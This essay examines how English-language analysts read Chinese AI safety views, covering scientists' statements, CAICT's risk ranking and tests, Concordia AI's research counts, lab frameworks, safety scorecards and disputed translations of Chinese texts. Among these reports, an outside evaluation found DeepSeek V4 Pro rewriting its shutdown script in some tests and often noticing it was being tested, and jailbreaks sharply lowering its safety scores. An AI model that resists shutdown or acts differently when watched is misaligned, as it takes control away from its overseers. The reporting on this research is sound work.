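Elmgren examines the public statements of three scientists who often discuss safety but get less Western coverage than some others. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI has the longest record. In a 2015 article he argued that there was no fundamental obstacle to building a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people are, but said nobody could yet know whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that traced the risks of human-level AI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness". Elmgren considers these categories close to the ones Western researchers use.

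The details are less impressive. In the 2021 paper, Huang's team wants AI to develop something like human consciousness, partly so that people can interpret it better. Elsewhere, the team says consciousness would let a machine escape control. It recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then in the next paragraph calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a simulation of the whole brain would do. A short English summary would probably keep the categories and omit these inconsistencies, so reading the full text can lower an outsider's estimate of Chinese thinking as well as raise it.

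Huang is also hard to place in the argument over slowing down. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, and in a mid-2025 interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, a claim Elmgren finds implausible. Yet in the same interview he preferred stronger defences to slower progress. Asked whether capability and safety contradict each other, he replied that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the answer was a stronger shield. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾 (maodun), combines the characters for spear and shield, so his reply plays on a word in the question, and the wordplay is lost in English.

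Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory came to the subject later. His "45-degree law" comes with a scheme that sorts safety techniques into three layers. The first is rough alignment through training, the second is methods that let people intervene in a system, and the third is systems that reflect on their own values. Elmgren finds some of the sorting odd and thinks the scheme mostly points vaguely to research topics. Zhou also proposes moving from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", which suggests a new way of building models, but Elmgren sees little in the laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model that differs from standard training. But the laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

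Statements by Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, are the hardest to translate. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once robots were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers can't explain or reliably steer neural networks, a much more limited problem than a machine takeover. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops 主观意识 (zhuguan yishi), literally "subjective consciousness". Elmgren thinks this probably refers to long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan.

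An English reader who sees the literal phrase may think Zhang is worried about sentient machines, although his concern is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control. Readers could make the same mistake with TC260's first framework, which warned of AI becoming self-aware.

### Why they say it

Elmgren argues that speeches to Chinese listeners would be a poor way to fool foreigners. He adds that even a badly executed deception would have had its main effect at home. Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI will have heard few voices on the subject more authoritative than these three, and the party has to work with the resulting opinions.

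This deals fairly well with deceit but not with the desire for status that Elmgren suspects in some experts. He thinks that motive is more likely when their involvement is recent or thin. Huang's involvement is longstanding but thin, while Zhou's is recent but substantial. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers.

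Funding looks like a weaker motive, at least for younger people. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cautions that no available figures show how much such groups receive. Corvino also argues that the rules on charities favour work inside established institutions. So a professor or the head of a state laboratory might gain from raising the subject, while an independent researcher would be unlikely to make much money from it.

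Scholars outside computer science also write about extreme risks, and their essays in Chinese journals get even less foreign attention. Concordia AI summarizes one by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the two groups that drafted model AI laws. Zhou cites warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, with strict criteria to prevent abuse. He also argues that regulation would help China influence the world's rules, so his case rests on national interest as well as safety. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists reconstruct dangerous biological material.

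### The doubters

Scepticism is harder to document in English, partly because Elmgren chose scientists who are vocal about safety and Concordia AI gathers expert statements on risk. A Chinese scientist who thinks that talk of catastrophe is nonsense has little reason to give a lecture about it, and neither source is likely to include them. English readers who follow these sources may therefore overestimate how worried Chinese scientists are.

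The doubt that appears is mostly about priorities. In 2022 Zhang dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons and pointed to fraud with faked audio and video as a danger already present. Zhou Hui acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. Chinese state media were blunter in September 2026, when, according to Lee, they called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook".

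That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security and hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society. Lee uses the essay to argue that China's main debate is between control and speed, while America's is between safety and speed, and that the Chinese who worry about extreme risks have much less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries. She is probably right about who has more power. Chen's essay is weaker evidence for what Chinese experts in general think, since we would expect a minister responsible for counter-espionage to start with hostile forces.

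### CAICT's ranking and its tests

The most carefully argued case for ranking extreme risks lower comes from CAICT, the state-affiliated institute that tests many Chinese models. CAICT contributed to two reports dated 2025 that are easy to confuse because their names are nearly the same. Jeffrey Ding covered both in ChinAI. One, a set of slides on "safety/security governance", lists "value alignment lapses" among unknown risks and reports that all 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. The other, which CAICT published on 24 November 2025, contains the ranking of loss of control.

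In the November report, CAICT sets priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

| Priority | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely risks that current systems already show |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AI as capable as humans |
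| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope |

CAICT accepts that loss of control would be extremely severe, but ranks it lower because it considers the risk unlikely soon and the technology immature. The method almost guarantees that result, since any danger that has not yet arisen scores low on two of the three measures. Multiplying probability by the size of the harm could easily produce a different ranking. CAICT still asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and within three months it had added loss of control to its safety benchmark.

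CAICT's tests show that it treats the misuse of code-writing models as urgent. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, and fewer than 40 percent of more advanced prompt attacks.

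CAICT, an institute close to the industry ministry, published results unflattering to Chinese companies, including that two of the 15 models were high-risk. But ChinAI notes that CAICT made most of the results anonymous, so even a fluent reader of Chinese can't tell which two models those were.

Even a regular reader can miss such tests. In 2025 Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking to little more than hallucination, but he corrected himself after finding the assessments of coding models. CAICT has since moved on to testing agents. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* (2026) lists CAICT's results for the second quarter of 2026 among the items offered for translation.

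The November report contains nothing on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks. Experts had also raised them at the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. That July, the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, where, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse of AI for such weapons.

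The association remains obscure, even though its purpose includes talking to foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment studied it in June 2025 and found little public information, so better translation would not have helped much.

### Counting the research

Concordia AI's annual report on the state of AI safety in China comes closest to a census of the field. Concordia writes it in English for foreign readers, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the first edition to participants in Britain's 2023 summit. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), staff collected papers and preprints with a substantial Chinese contribution, from April 2023 to May 2024, and kept only those about large models or AI for scientific research. This gave them a clean dataset but excluded many safety papers on smaller models. They also left out military weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security.

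To identify research groups, Concordia AI took the last two or three names on each paper, usually the senior people who guided the work. It counted a group as key if at least one member held that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the first edition because Concordia AI had raised the threshold. It used conference prizes and a citation ranking as a proxy for quality, and 8 of the 11 groups had a leading researcher who had won a prize, appeared in the ranking, or both. Concordia AI calls these measures incomplete and lagging.

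By this count, Chinese researchers produced an average of nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. For the 2026 edition, published in July, Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

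The rise is real, but "nearly four times as many" is too precise. The later figures each cover a single month, which conference deadlines can inflate, and research on large models has grown everywhere. A paper counted as frontier safety can also concern *anquan* in its other sense. The papers in the 2024 edition include two benchmarks from Shanghai AI Laboratory, one with questions about biological harm and cyberattack and another that tests models for Chinese values such as harmony.

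Most of these technical papers are in English, because machine-learning researchers write for the same conferences. Mahnken could have found several dozen of them without knowing Chinese. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of the American podcast Cognitive Revolution made after its host spent two weeks in China in July 2026, argues against what he calls the "but China" endpoint, the claim that Beijing's indifference makes American safety rules pointless. On technical research, at least, people who make that claim mostly haven't looked at what Chinese researchers publish.

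### What the laboratories publish

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Tse, presents it as a first for China. The framework takes its structure from the "45-degree law". Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that the developer needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing a red line means that development or deployment should stop. The laboratory first tested models against these lines in July 2025. None had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Both the framework and the tests are available in English.

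The framework does not bind anyone outside the laboratory, and the companies with the most-used models have disclosed less about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that it could match to the specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

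Counting against all 857 models makes this look worse than it is. The nine companies average about 95 models each, presumably including many sizes and variants of the same model, and nobody would expect a separate safety report for every one. Most results from CAICT's assessment of 15 coding models would also be excluded, because anonymous results can't be matched to specific models. But nine results in time for launch is still very few, and Chinese-language sources could not plausibly account for the rest.

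The companies may well test more than they publish. Lee cites a press report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks internally without publishing the results. It isn't obliged to publish them. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who directs an institute of AI governance, said in an interview summarized in ChinAI that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. Foreigners and most Chinese readers don't see the information that goes to a regulator.

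DeepSeek then paid for an outside test of its V4 Pro model in November 2026. The results appeared in English as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no right to revise the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia AI found the model less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model can help people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

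The findings on safeguards were worse. Under jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The model altered the script meant to switch it off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognized that it was being tested in this way, so these percentages may not carry over to real use. The 40 percent figure is more relevant for an open model, since anyone can download the weights and run them without guardrails.

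A company that commissions such a test and lets the results stand risks more than one that signs a pledge, which makes its signal more credible. But this is only one test of one model, and the organization that ran it depends on good relations with the Chinese industry.

For the other laboratories, English-language readers rely heavily on Concordia AI's newsletter. Its October 2026 briefs covered ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking (when a model games its target instead of doing the task), and Moonshot's curbs on the use of its Kimi model for cyber offence. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety.

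Zhipu and its rival MiniMax have also had to describe their safety work to investors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* points to their stock-market disclosures as a new source. Both companies listed in Hong Kong, where prospectuses are published in English and Chinese, so assessors can read the safety passages without a translator.

Much of what outsiders lack, then, is not waiting in Chinese:

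| Material | Published in | What an English reader can get |
|---|---|---|
| Most speeches by Huang, Zhou and Zhang | Chinese | Elmgren's essay |
| CAICT's November 2025 report | Chinese | Concordia AI's summary, ChinAI's translation |
| Technical safety papers | Mostly English | The originals |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | English and Chinese | The original |
| Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | English | The original |
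| Names behind most of CAICT's results | Unpublished | Nothing |
| DeepSeek's internal frontier tests | Unpublished | Nothing |

Observers differ on how far the companies' attitudes have changed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the Shanghai conference, including that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. By December, the newspaper column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argued that the industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. The DeepSeek test fits Thorbecke's view, and the SemiAnalysis count fits the impression from Shanghai.

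### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the pause letter that Huang signed, grades AI companies twice a year. Its summer *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies in six domains, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators, largely from public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey. Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, but neither did the French company Mistral or the American company xAI, so failing to answer was not specific to Chinese companies.

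The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Meta and xAI also got a D, and no company did better than a C-plus. In July 2025, the institute had given both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F, but cautioned that it was scoring companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which count for less in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI by law.

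Alibaba's grade is the one that better use of Chinese sources would be most likely to change. According to Concordia AI, the company published a report in 2025 on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content-screening tools, which is the kind of evidence a reviewer would want from a company that ignored the survey. But the effect would be small. The institute counts a D as 1.0 and a C as 2.0, so if the six domains weigh equally, raising one of them by a full letter adds about 0.17 to the overall score. That might raise Alibaba from a D- to a D, but not to a C.

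Other Chinese material would not help the companies. CAICT's tests of coding models would count against Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu if the names were public. The files companies submit to register a chatbot might contain a good deal of testing, much of it about political content, but only regulators see them. Existential safety was the weakest category for the whole industry, and the Chinese companies have published little about it in any language.

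Two of the laboratories with recent safety news, ByteDance and Moonshot, don't appear in the index. Reading Chinese-language sources might have changed which companies the institute chose to grade.

The DeepSeek assessment came out four months after the summer edition, so the reviewers can use it next time without a translator. They will have to decide how much to credit the company for commissioning the test and how much to mark it down because the model rewrote its shutdown scripts.

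## Documented misreadings and disputes over translation

Slow or missing translations explain only part of what English-language assessments get wrong. Analysts also disagree about Chinese texts they have all read, and sometimes one of them is plainly mistaken. Several of these disputes concern AI, while others concern China's aims in general. The general disputes matter for AI too, because an analyst who believes that Beijing wants to dominate the world will not expect it to keep an agreement on AI risks.

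### A major centre or the primary one

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for developing AI up to 2030. One phrase in it, 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, became famous abroad. Word by word, it reads "become world main [or major] (zhuyao) artificial intelligence innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and its nouns usually don't show whether they are singular or plural, so the grammar leaves open whether China meant to be the centre or one of several.

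English-language sources translate China's AI goal differently. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists, translates it as "the world's primary AI innovation center". Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) uses "a major center", and *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), published in 中国经贸聚焦·英文版, the English edition of a Chinese trade magazine, uses "premier".

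An essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation quotes the "primary" version of China's AI plan and describes its effect. Eric Schmidt cited the plan when he warned that China could pull ahead of America in AI, and senior American officers used it to argue that their country was losing ground. A few weeks after the plan came out, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, so talk of a race for a single top place was already common. Li Meng, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, denied that the plan aimed to challenge any country's international status.

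The plan's wording elsewhere suggests that "a major" is the better translation. In 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", the same two words, "world" and zhuyao, describe a group. But "primary" is defensible, since zhuyao often means "main". Paul Triolo, one of the four translators, kept the wording in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) and called the goal "attention-grabbing". DigiChina also asked readers of the full translation to send in corrections.

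The choice of translation mattered less than the fame of the phrase suggests. The same sentence of the plan wants Chinese AI to reach a "world-leading level" (世界领先水平) overall by 2030, so Schmidt could have made his argument from Caixin Global's version. Caixin Global's headline is further from the Chinese than any of the translations. It gives 2025 as the date for world leadership, while the article itself lists theoretical breakthroughs for 2025 and the major centre for 2030. DigiChina's own commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, warned that the plan was "packed with vagaries and grandiose ambitions", but the people who quoted the translation mostly ignored this.

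The difference between "a" and "the" still matters somewhat for AI safety intentions, because a government set on being first has more reason to skimp on precautions than one content to be among the leaders.

### Xi on open source

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time, and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported the same day that he had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, and Quartz (2026) described a bid to make China the leading advocate of open-source AI. Moonshot launched its very large Kimi K3 model at the same time, which made the message seem clearer.

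Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that many people took the line to mean China was doubling down on open-weight releases whatever the risks. He disputes that reading, pointing out that Xi offered four views on AI and that openness was only the first. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". This echoes a formula Xi has used since 2014, in which security and development depend on each other. One of China's main rules on generative AI also requires equal emphasis on both.

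The phrase "open source and openness" (开源开放) comes from the 2017 plan, so it could not originally have referred to large language models. It meant sharing software and technical advances in general. Webster concludes that Beijing supports open models, puts equal emphasis on control, and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster is right about the words, but the age of the phrase supports both sides. A formula that officials have repeated for nine years is weak evidence of a new commitment. But Xi kept using it after officials had seen what open models could do, which suggests that they are fairly comfortable with such models. Webster also names nobody who held the view he corrects. Semafor and Quartz led with the first of Xi's four points, as news reports do, and a reader who stopped there would have missed the second, but neither wrote that Xi dismissed the risks.

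Specialists gave a fuller account within days. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) agreed that China was not about to abandon open source, but added that regulation was becoming a higher priority for Beijing and that stability ranked ahead of short-term gains. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that she expected stricter rules on what Chinese companies could release.

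The speech could also be misread in the opposite way. It ended with a call to improve measures against "loss of control" (失控), which many people who work on AI safety abroad welcomed. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin calls this Xi's first known use of the term specifically about AI. At a Politburo session that January, he had applied it to future technologies in general. She thinks he probably meant AI systems misbehaving, but doubts that this shows concern about alignment, the problem of giving a machine the goals its makers intend.

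Her doubt is reasonable, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theoretical journal used "human control" more broadly still, to include preserving people's judgement and power in the age of AI. Webster cites a similar warning from Matt Sheehan, but adds that the disasters foreign safety researchers fear would surely be among the things Xi wants to avoid.

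Xi's reference in the speech to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is easier to interpret, because TC260's framework uses yansheng (衍生), "secondary", for AI's indirect effects on society. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi mentioned these risks prominently, whereas leaders used to mention safety briefly at the end. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

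Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) prints each Chinese paragraph alongside an English version that Anthropic's model Claude produced and the newsletter Sinocism edited. In the English, Xi asks how "safety" can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions. The Chinese word is *anquan*, which Webster translates as "security" in Xi's second point. A reader who used both translations would think Xi had raised separate subjects.

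### Predictions that open releases would end

Around the time of the speech, by contrast, there were media reports that China might restrict access to its open-source models and an emerging discussion of export controls on AI, according to Arcesati. Trivium China described growing speculation that safety worries would force regulators to stop open releases.

This does not appear in any Chinese text. Since 2020, China has required export licences for voice-recognition interfaces and personalized recommendation technology, which gives it a possible legal instrument, but neither entry covers model weights in general. A month after Xi's speech, Webster still described the matter as undecided. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, but Graylin and colleagues were less confident that this would last.

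The reports may yet turn out to be right, but it would be a mistake to treat a discussion inside the government as a rule, or to assume its motive. Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of controls came from worry about how AI behaves or from a wish to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. A licence requirement could block the same file for either reason, but only the first would show concern about AI safety.

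Company decisions can mislead observers in a similar way. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba offered the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 model only as an online service, which anyone expecting a clampdown could have taken as an early sign. Webster thinks Alibaba probably had commercial reasons, because it rents out computing power and earns more when customers run models on its machines. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models.

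Webster also asks why so many English-speaking analysts expected a ban. He is unconvinced by the common theory that open models would help dissidents, because people in China must prove their identity to get online, the models have some political discipline built into their weights, and running the most capable ones can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks are more likely to trigger a ban. An American and British government analysis found that Chinese models lagged well behind American ones in offensive hacking, but that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work.

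A demonstration that AI could help make a pathogen might also alarm Chinese leaders. Even then, Webster thinks they might choose milder remedies, such as removing dangerous information from training data. Several Chinese experts told him that American models are about six months ahead, so the Americans would probably encounter any new danger first and Beijing would have time to react.

Webster describes these as hypotheses from conversations, and nobody can check them against a document. But they explain the continued releases at least as well as the idea that Beijing doesn't care about the risks. The prediction of a ban rested largely on a foreign theory of what Chinese leaders ought to fear.

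### Whether extreme risk is a Chinese concern

English-language writers often state that Chinese policy does not treat AI as a threat to human survival. After a trip to Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues similarly concluded that proposals built around loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese counterparts, and that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical harm had better prospects.

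Xi had referred to loss of control at the same conference, and TC260's frameworks have discussed it since 2024, so it is wrong to say that the idea is absent from Chinese policy. It is nearly absent from the binding rules, which mostly concern other harms. Lu confirms that Chinese decision-makers used to regard the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, and she thinks the government's language changed as Chinese models approached the frontier.

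The conclusion in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* may still hold, because it concerns what Chinese participants would agree to discuss. A leader can mention a danger in a speech while his officials prefer to negotiate about something easier. Xi's words should carry more weight than conference impressions in judging official policy, and perhaps less in planning a meeting's agenda.

Chinese officials tend to write about loss of control or risks to human survival rather than use a fixed equivalent of the English term "existential risk". An analyst who searches for that equivalent will find little and may conclude that officials do not discuss the subject.

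### RAND and the hawkish translations

The most detailed accusations of mistranslation concern China's overall strategy. *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) devotes a chapter to Chinese sources that four prominent writers had cited. RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government, published the report in October 2025. The four writers, all of whom know Chinese, are Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden; Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term; Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia; and Nadège Rolland, a former adviser to the French defence ministry.

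Mazarr and colleagues agree that Beijing wants more influence at America's expense. They doubt that the sources reveal a fixed plan for dominance that would make any stable arrangement impossible, and call their argument "one of degree". They say some of the writers chose English words more hawkish than the Chinese supports, and give four examples.

**Xianshouqi (先手棋).** In 2009 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, told a conference of Chinese ambassadors to 多下先手棋. Doshi translated this as "make more offensive moves" and used it as evidence that China had adopted a more assertive strategy. In board games, the term describes a move that gives a player the initiative, and Mazarr and colleagues suggest "taking the initiative". The paragraph as a whole supports their reading, since Hu also asked the ambassadors to accept international responsibilities and to act within China's capabilities. But the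 sentence itself is about China's core interests and calls for steering events in China's favour. Mazarr and colleagues also use "preemptive moves" in their own translation of the paragraph, which sounds no milder in a military context. Doshi's phrase is slightly too strong.

In a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, Pottinger and two co-authors discussed a speech in which Xi said that China's struggle with Western countries was irreconcilable and would sometimes be very "sharp" (*jianrui*, 尖锐). A Chinese military textbook quotes the line, then states that using war to protect national interests does not contradict peaceful development. Pottinger and his co-authors inferred that the textbook took "sharp" to mean violent. Mazarr and colleagues reply that the December 2012 speech is about ideological subversion, and that "intense" or "pointed" would fit better. Both sides accept "sharp" as a literal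 translation, so they disagree about what can be inferred from it. The critics are right about the speech. The textbook is still evidence of what the army teaches its officers, and the critics don't offer a better explanation of why it puts the two sentences together.

**Zhuanzheng (专政).** In leaked remarks about the collapse of the Soviet Union, Xi said that the people who tried to save it lacked 专政工具 (zhuanzheng gongju). Pottinger and his co-authors translated this as "tools of dictatorship". Mazarr and colleagues object that the phrase does not contain the Chinese word for dictatorship, which they give as ducai (独裁), and propose "tools of executive power and control". They are mistaken, because zhuanzheng is the party's own word for dictatorship in the Marxist sense, and zhuanzheng gongju is the standard term for the army, the police and the courts as instruments of it. They concede in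 a footnote to the RAND report that the same word, in a phrase from China's constitution, is usually translated as "people's democratic dictatorship". They also argue that Xi was expressing fear of losing power, not praising dictators, which is a good point under either translation.

**Fabao (法宝).** Pottinger calls the party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates influence among people outside the party, a "magic weapon", translating fabao, a term Chinese leaders have used for it. He follows the party's translators, as the official English edition of Mao's works uses "magic weapons" for the three fabao Mao named in 1939, one of which was armed struggle. But Mazarr and colleagues note that the characters mean "magic treasure" and that a fabao in a story can be any enchanted object, including the door to anywhere in the Japanese cartoon *Doraemon*. Xi has also used the word for economic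 reform.

The chapter makes a stronger case about missing context than about individual words. Rolland quotes Yang Jiechi, then foreign minister, as saying that China is a big country and other countries are small ones. Mazarr and colleagues explain that Yang said this at a regional meeting in 2010, after the United States and 11 other countries had raised the South China Sea. He walked out for an hour, then came back and spoke angrily for half an hour. Mazarr and colleagues accept that the outburst probably shows how some Chinese officials think, but it was not a plan for expansion, and Rolland's readers would not have known that.

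Rudd treats a 2013 party directive, known as Document Number 9, as the start of an ideological assault on the United States. Mazarr and colleagues reply that the directive warns party members about ideas such as press freedom and constitutional democracy, does not mention the United States, and resembles warnings from earlier leaders. Their objection is sound, because Rudd read a text meant for a domestic audience as a message to foreigners.

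Mazarr and colleagues also question Doshi's use of Deng Xiaoping's motto taoguang yanghui (韬光养晦), which English writers often translate as "hide your strength, bide your time". Zhou Wenxing of Nanjing University prefers "keeping a low profile". The usual translation implies that China is waiting to strike, while Zhou's implies only caution. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that the phrase is ambiguous.

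RAND promoted *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) in its newsletter on 16 October 2025. The report's page now carries a notice that RAND has withdrawn it for further review. According to RAND's general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, RAND withdraws publications very rarely, either to uphold its standards or "for other reasons". *The Many Blunders of Trump's China Policy*, an opinion piece in the Indian outlet The Wire, attributes the withdrawal to the report's advice on Taiwan but gives no source.

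The withdrawal therefore does not establish whether the translations were accurate. RAND may have found errors, and the mistake over zhuanzheng is one a second reviewer should catch, but it may equally have objected to the policy advice. Judged by the Chinese wording, which anyone can check, the critics have the stronger case on xianshouqi and on context, and the weaker one on zhuanzheng and fabao.

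A newspaper account of the quarrel, republished by Pearls and Irritations, describes another case involving Pottinger. As Xi left the Kremlin in 2023, he made a remark to Vladimir Putin on camera. Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, quoted him as saying that the world was seeing changes unmatched in a hundred years and that "we are the ones driving these changes together". They argued that the remark revealed Xi as an architect of global turmoil.

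In the newspaper's more literal version, Xi calls "this" part of the century's great changes and suggests that he and Putin promote it together. The clip begins partway through the conversation, so it is unclear what "this" was, and it could have been something like a trade deal. In this version Xi does not boast of causing the upheaval, but he still wants to push something forward with Putin and connects it with the upheaval.

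Some disputes have no original text to check. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator, had threatened the United States with "hellfire". The word has no everyday Chinese equivalent, and many puzzled Chinese readers guessed that Li had used the idiom *wan huo zi fen* ("those who play with fire get burned"), a much milder warning that Chinese officials often use. The guess is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without a record of Li's words.

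Waixuan Weiji, a WeChat account run mainly by a translator at a Chinese state publishing group, wrote that few Western scholars truly master Chinese and that their understanding is sometimes superficial. The mistake over zhuanzheng shows that this can be true of the people correcting hawks as well as the hawks themselves.

### One sentence in a State Department paper

In November 2020 the US State Department's policy planning staff published a paper on the challenge from China. To support its conclusions about Beijing's long-term intentions, the paper quoted a 2013 speech by Xi, part of which appeared in a party journal in 2019. In a critique published by CSIS, Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard professor of Chinese foreign relations, argues that a problematic translation had a "critical effect" on the paper's analysis.

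In the English translation the State Department used, Xi tells the party to lay the foundation for a future in which China will "win the initiative and have the dominant position". The Chinese ends with three parallel phrases, 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win advantage, win the future". Youshi (优势) means an advantage or superiority, such as a football team has when it is ahead at half-time. "The dominant position" suggests that China would be above everyone else, and it makes a slogan read like a forecast.

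Xi's sentence is still competitive in the corrected translation. Just before it, he calls for a socialism superior to capitalism, a translation nobody disputes. A reader of the Chinese would conclude that Xi wants China's system to outdo the West's. The claim that he wants dominance would need other evidence, and the State Department paper did cite some. Johnston argues that officials should not base a conclusion about a country's long-term aims on one translator's choice, and he recommends that they routinely consult several experts.

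Checking the translation would take little effort. The disputed phrase is six characters long without the repeated verb, and a phone call to two or three good readers of Chinese would have turned up the problem. Such checks would also catch errors in the other direction. Johnston is hardly neutral in this debate, as he has long questioned the view that China suddenly became more assertive, and Mazarr and colleagues cite him on that subject against Doshi.

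### What China wants, and what it says

The broadest of these arguments has taken place in the American journal *International Security*. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) used computer-assisted text analysis to study 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on the phrases 斗争 (struggle), 东升西降 (the East is rising while the West declines) and 无意取代美国 (no intention of replacing the United States). They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with regime survival than with expansion, and that its aims are limited to matters such as its borders, Taiwan and trade.

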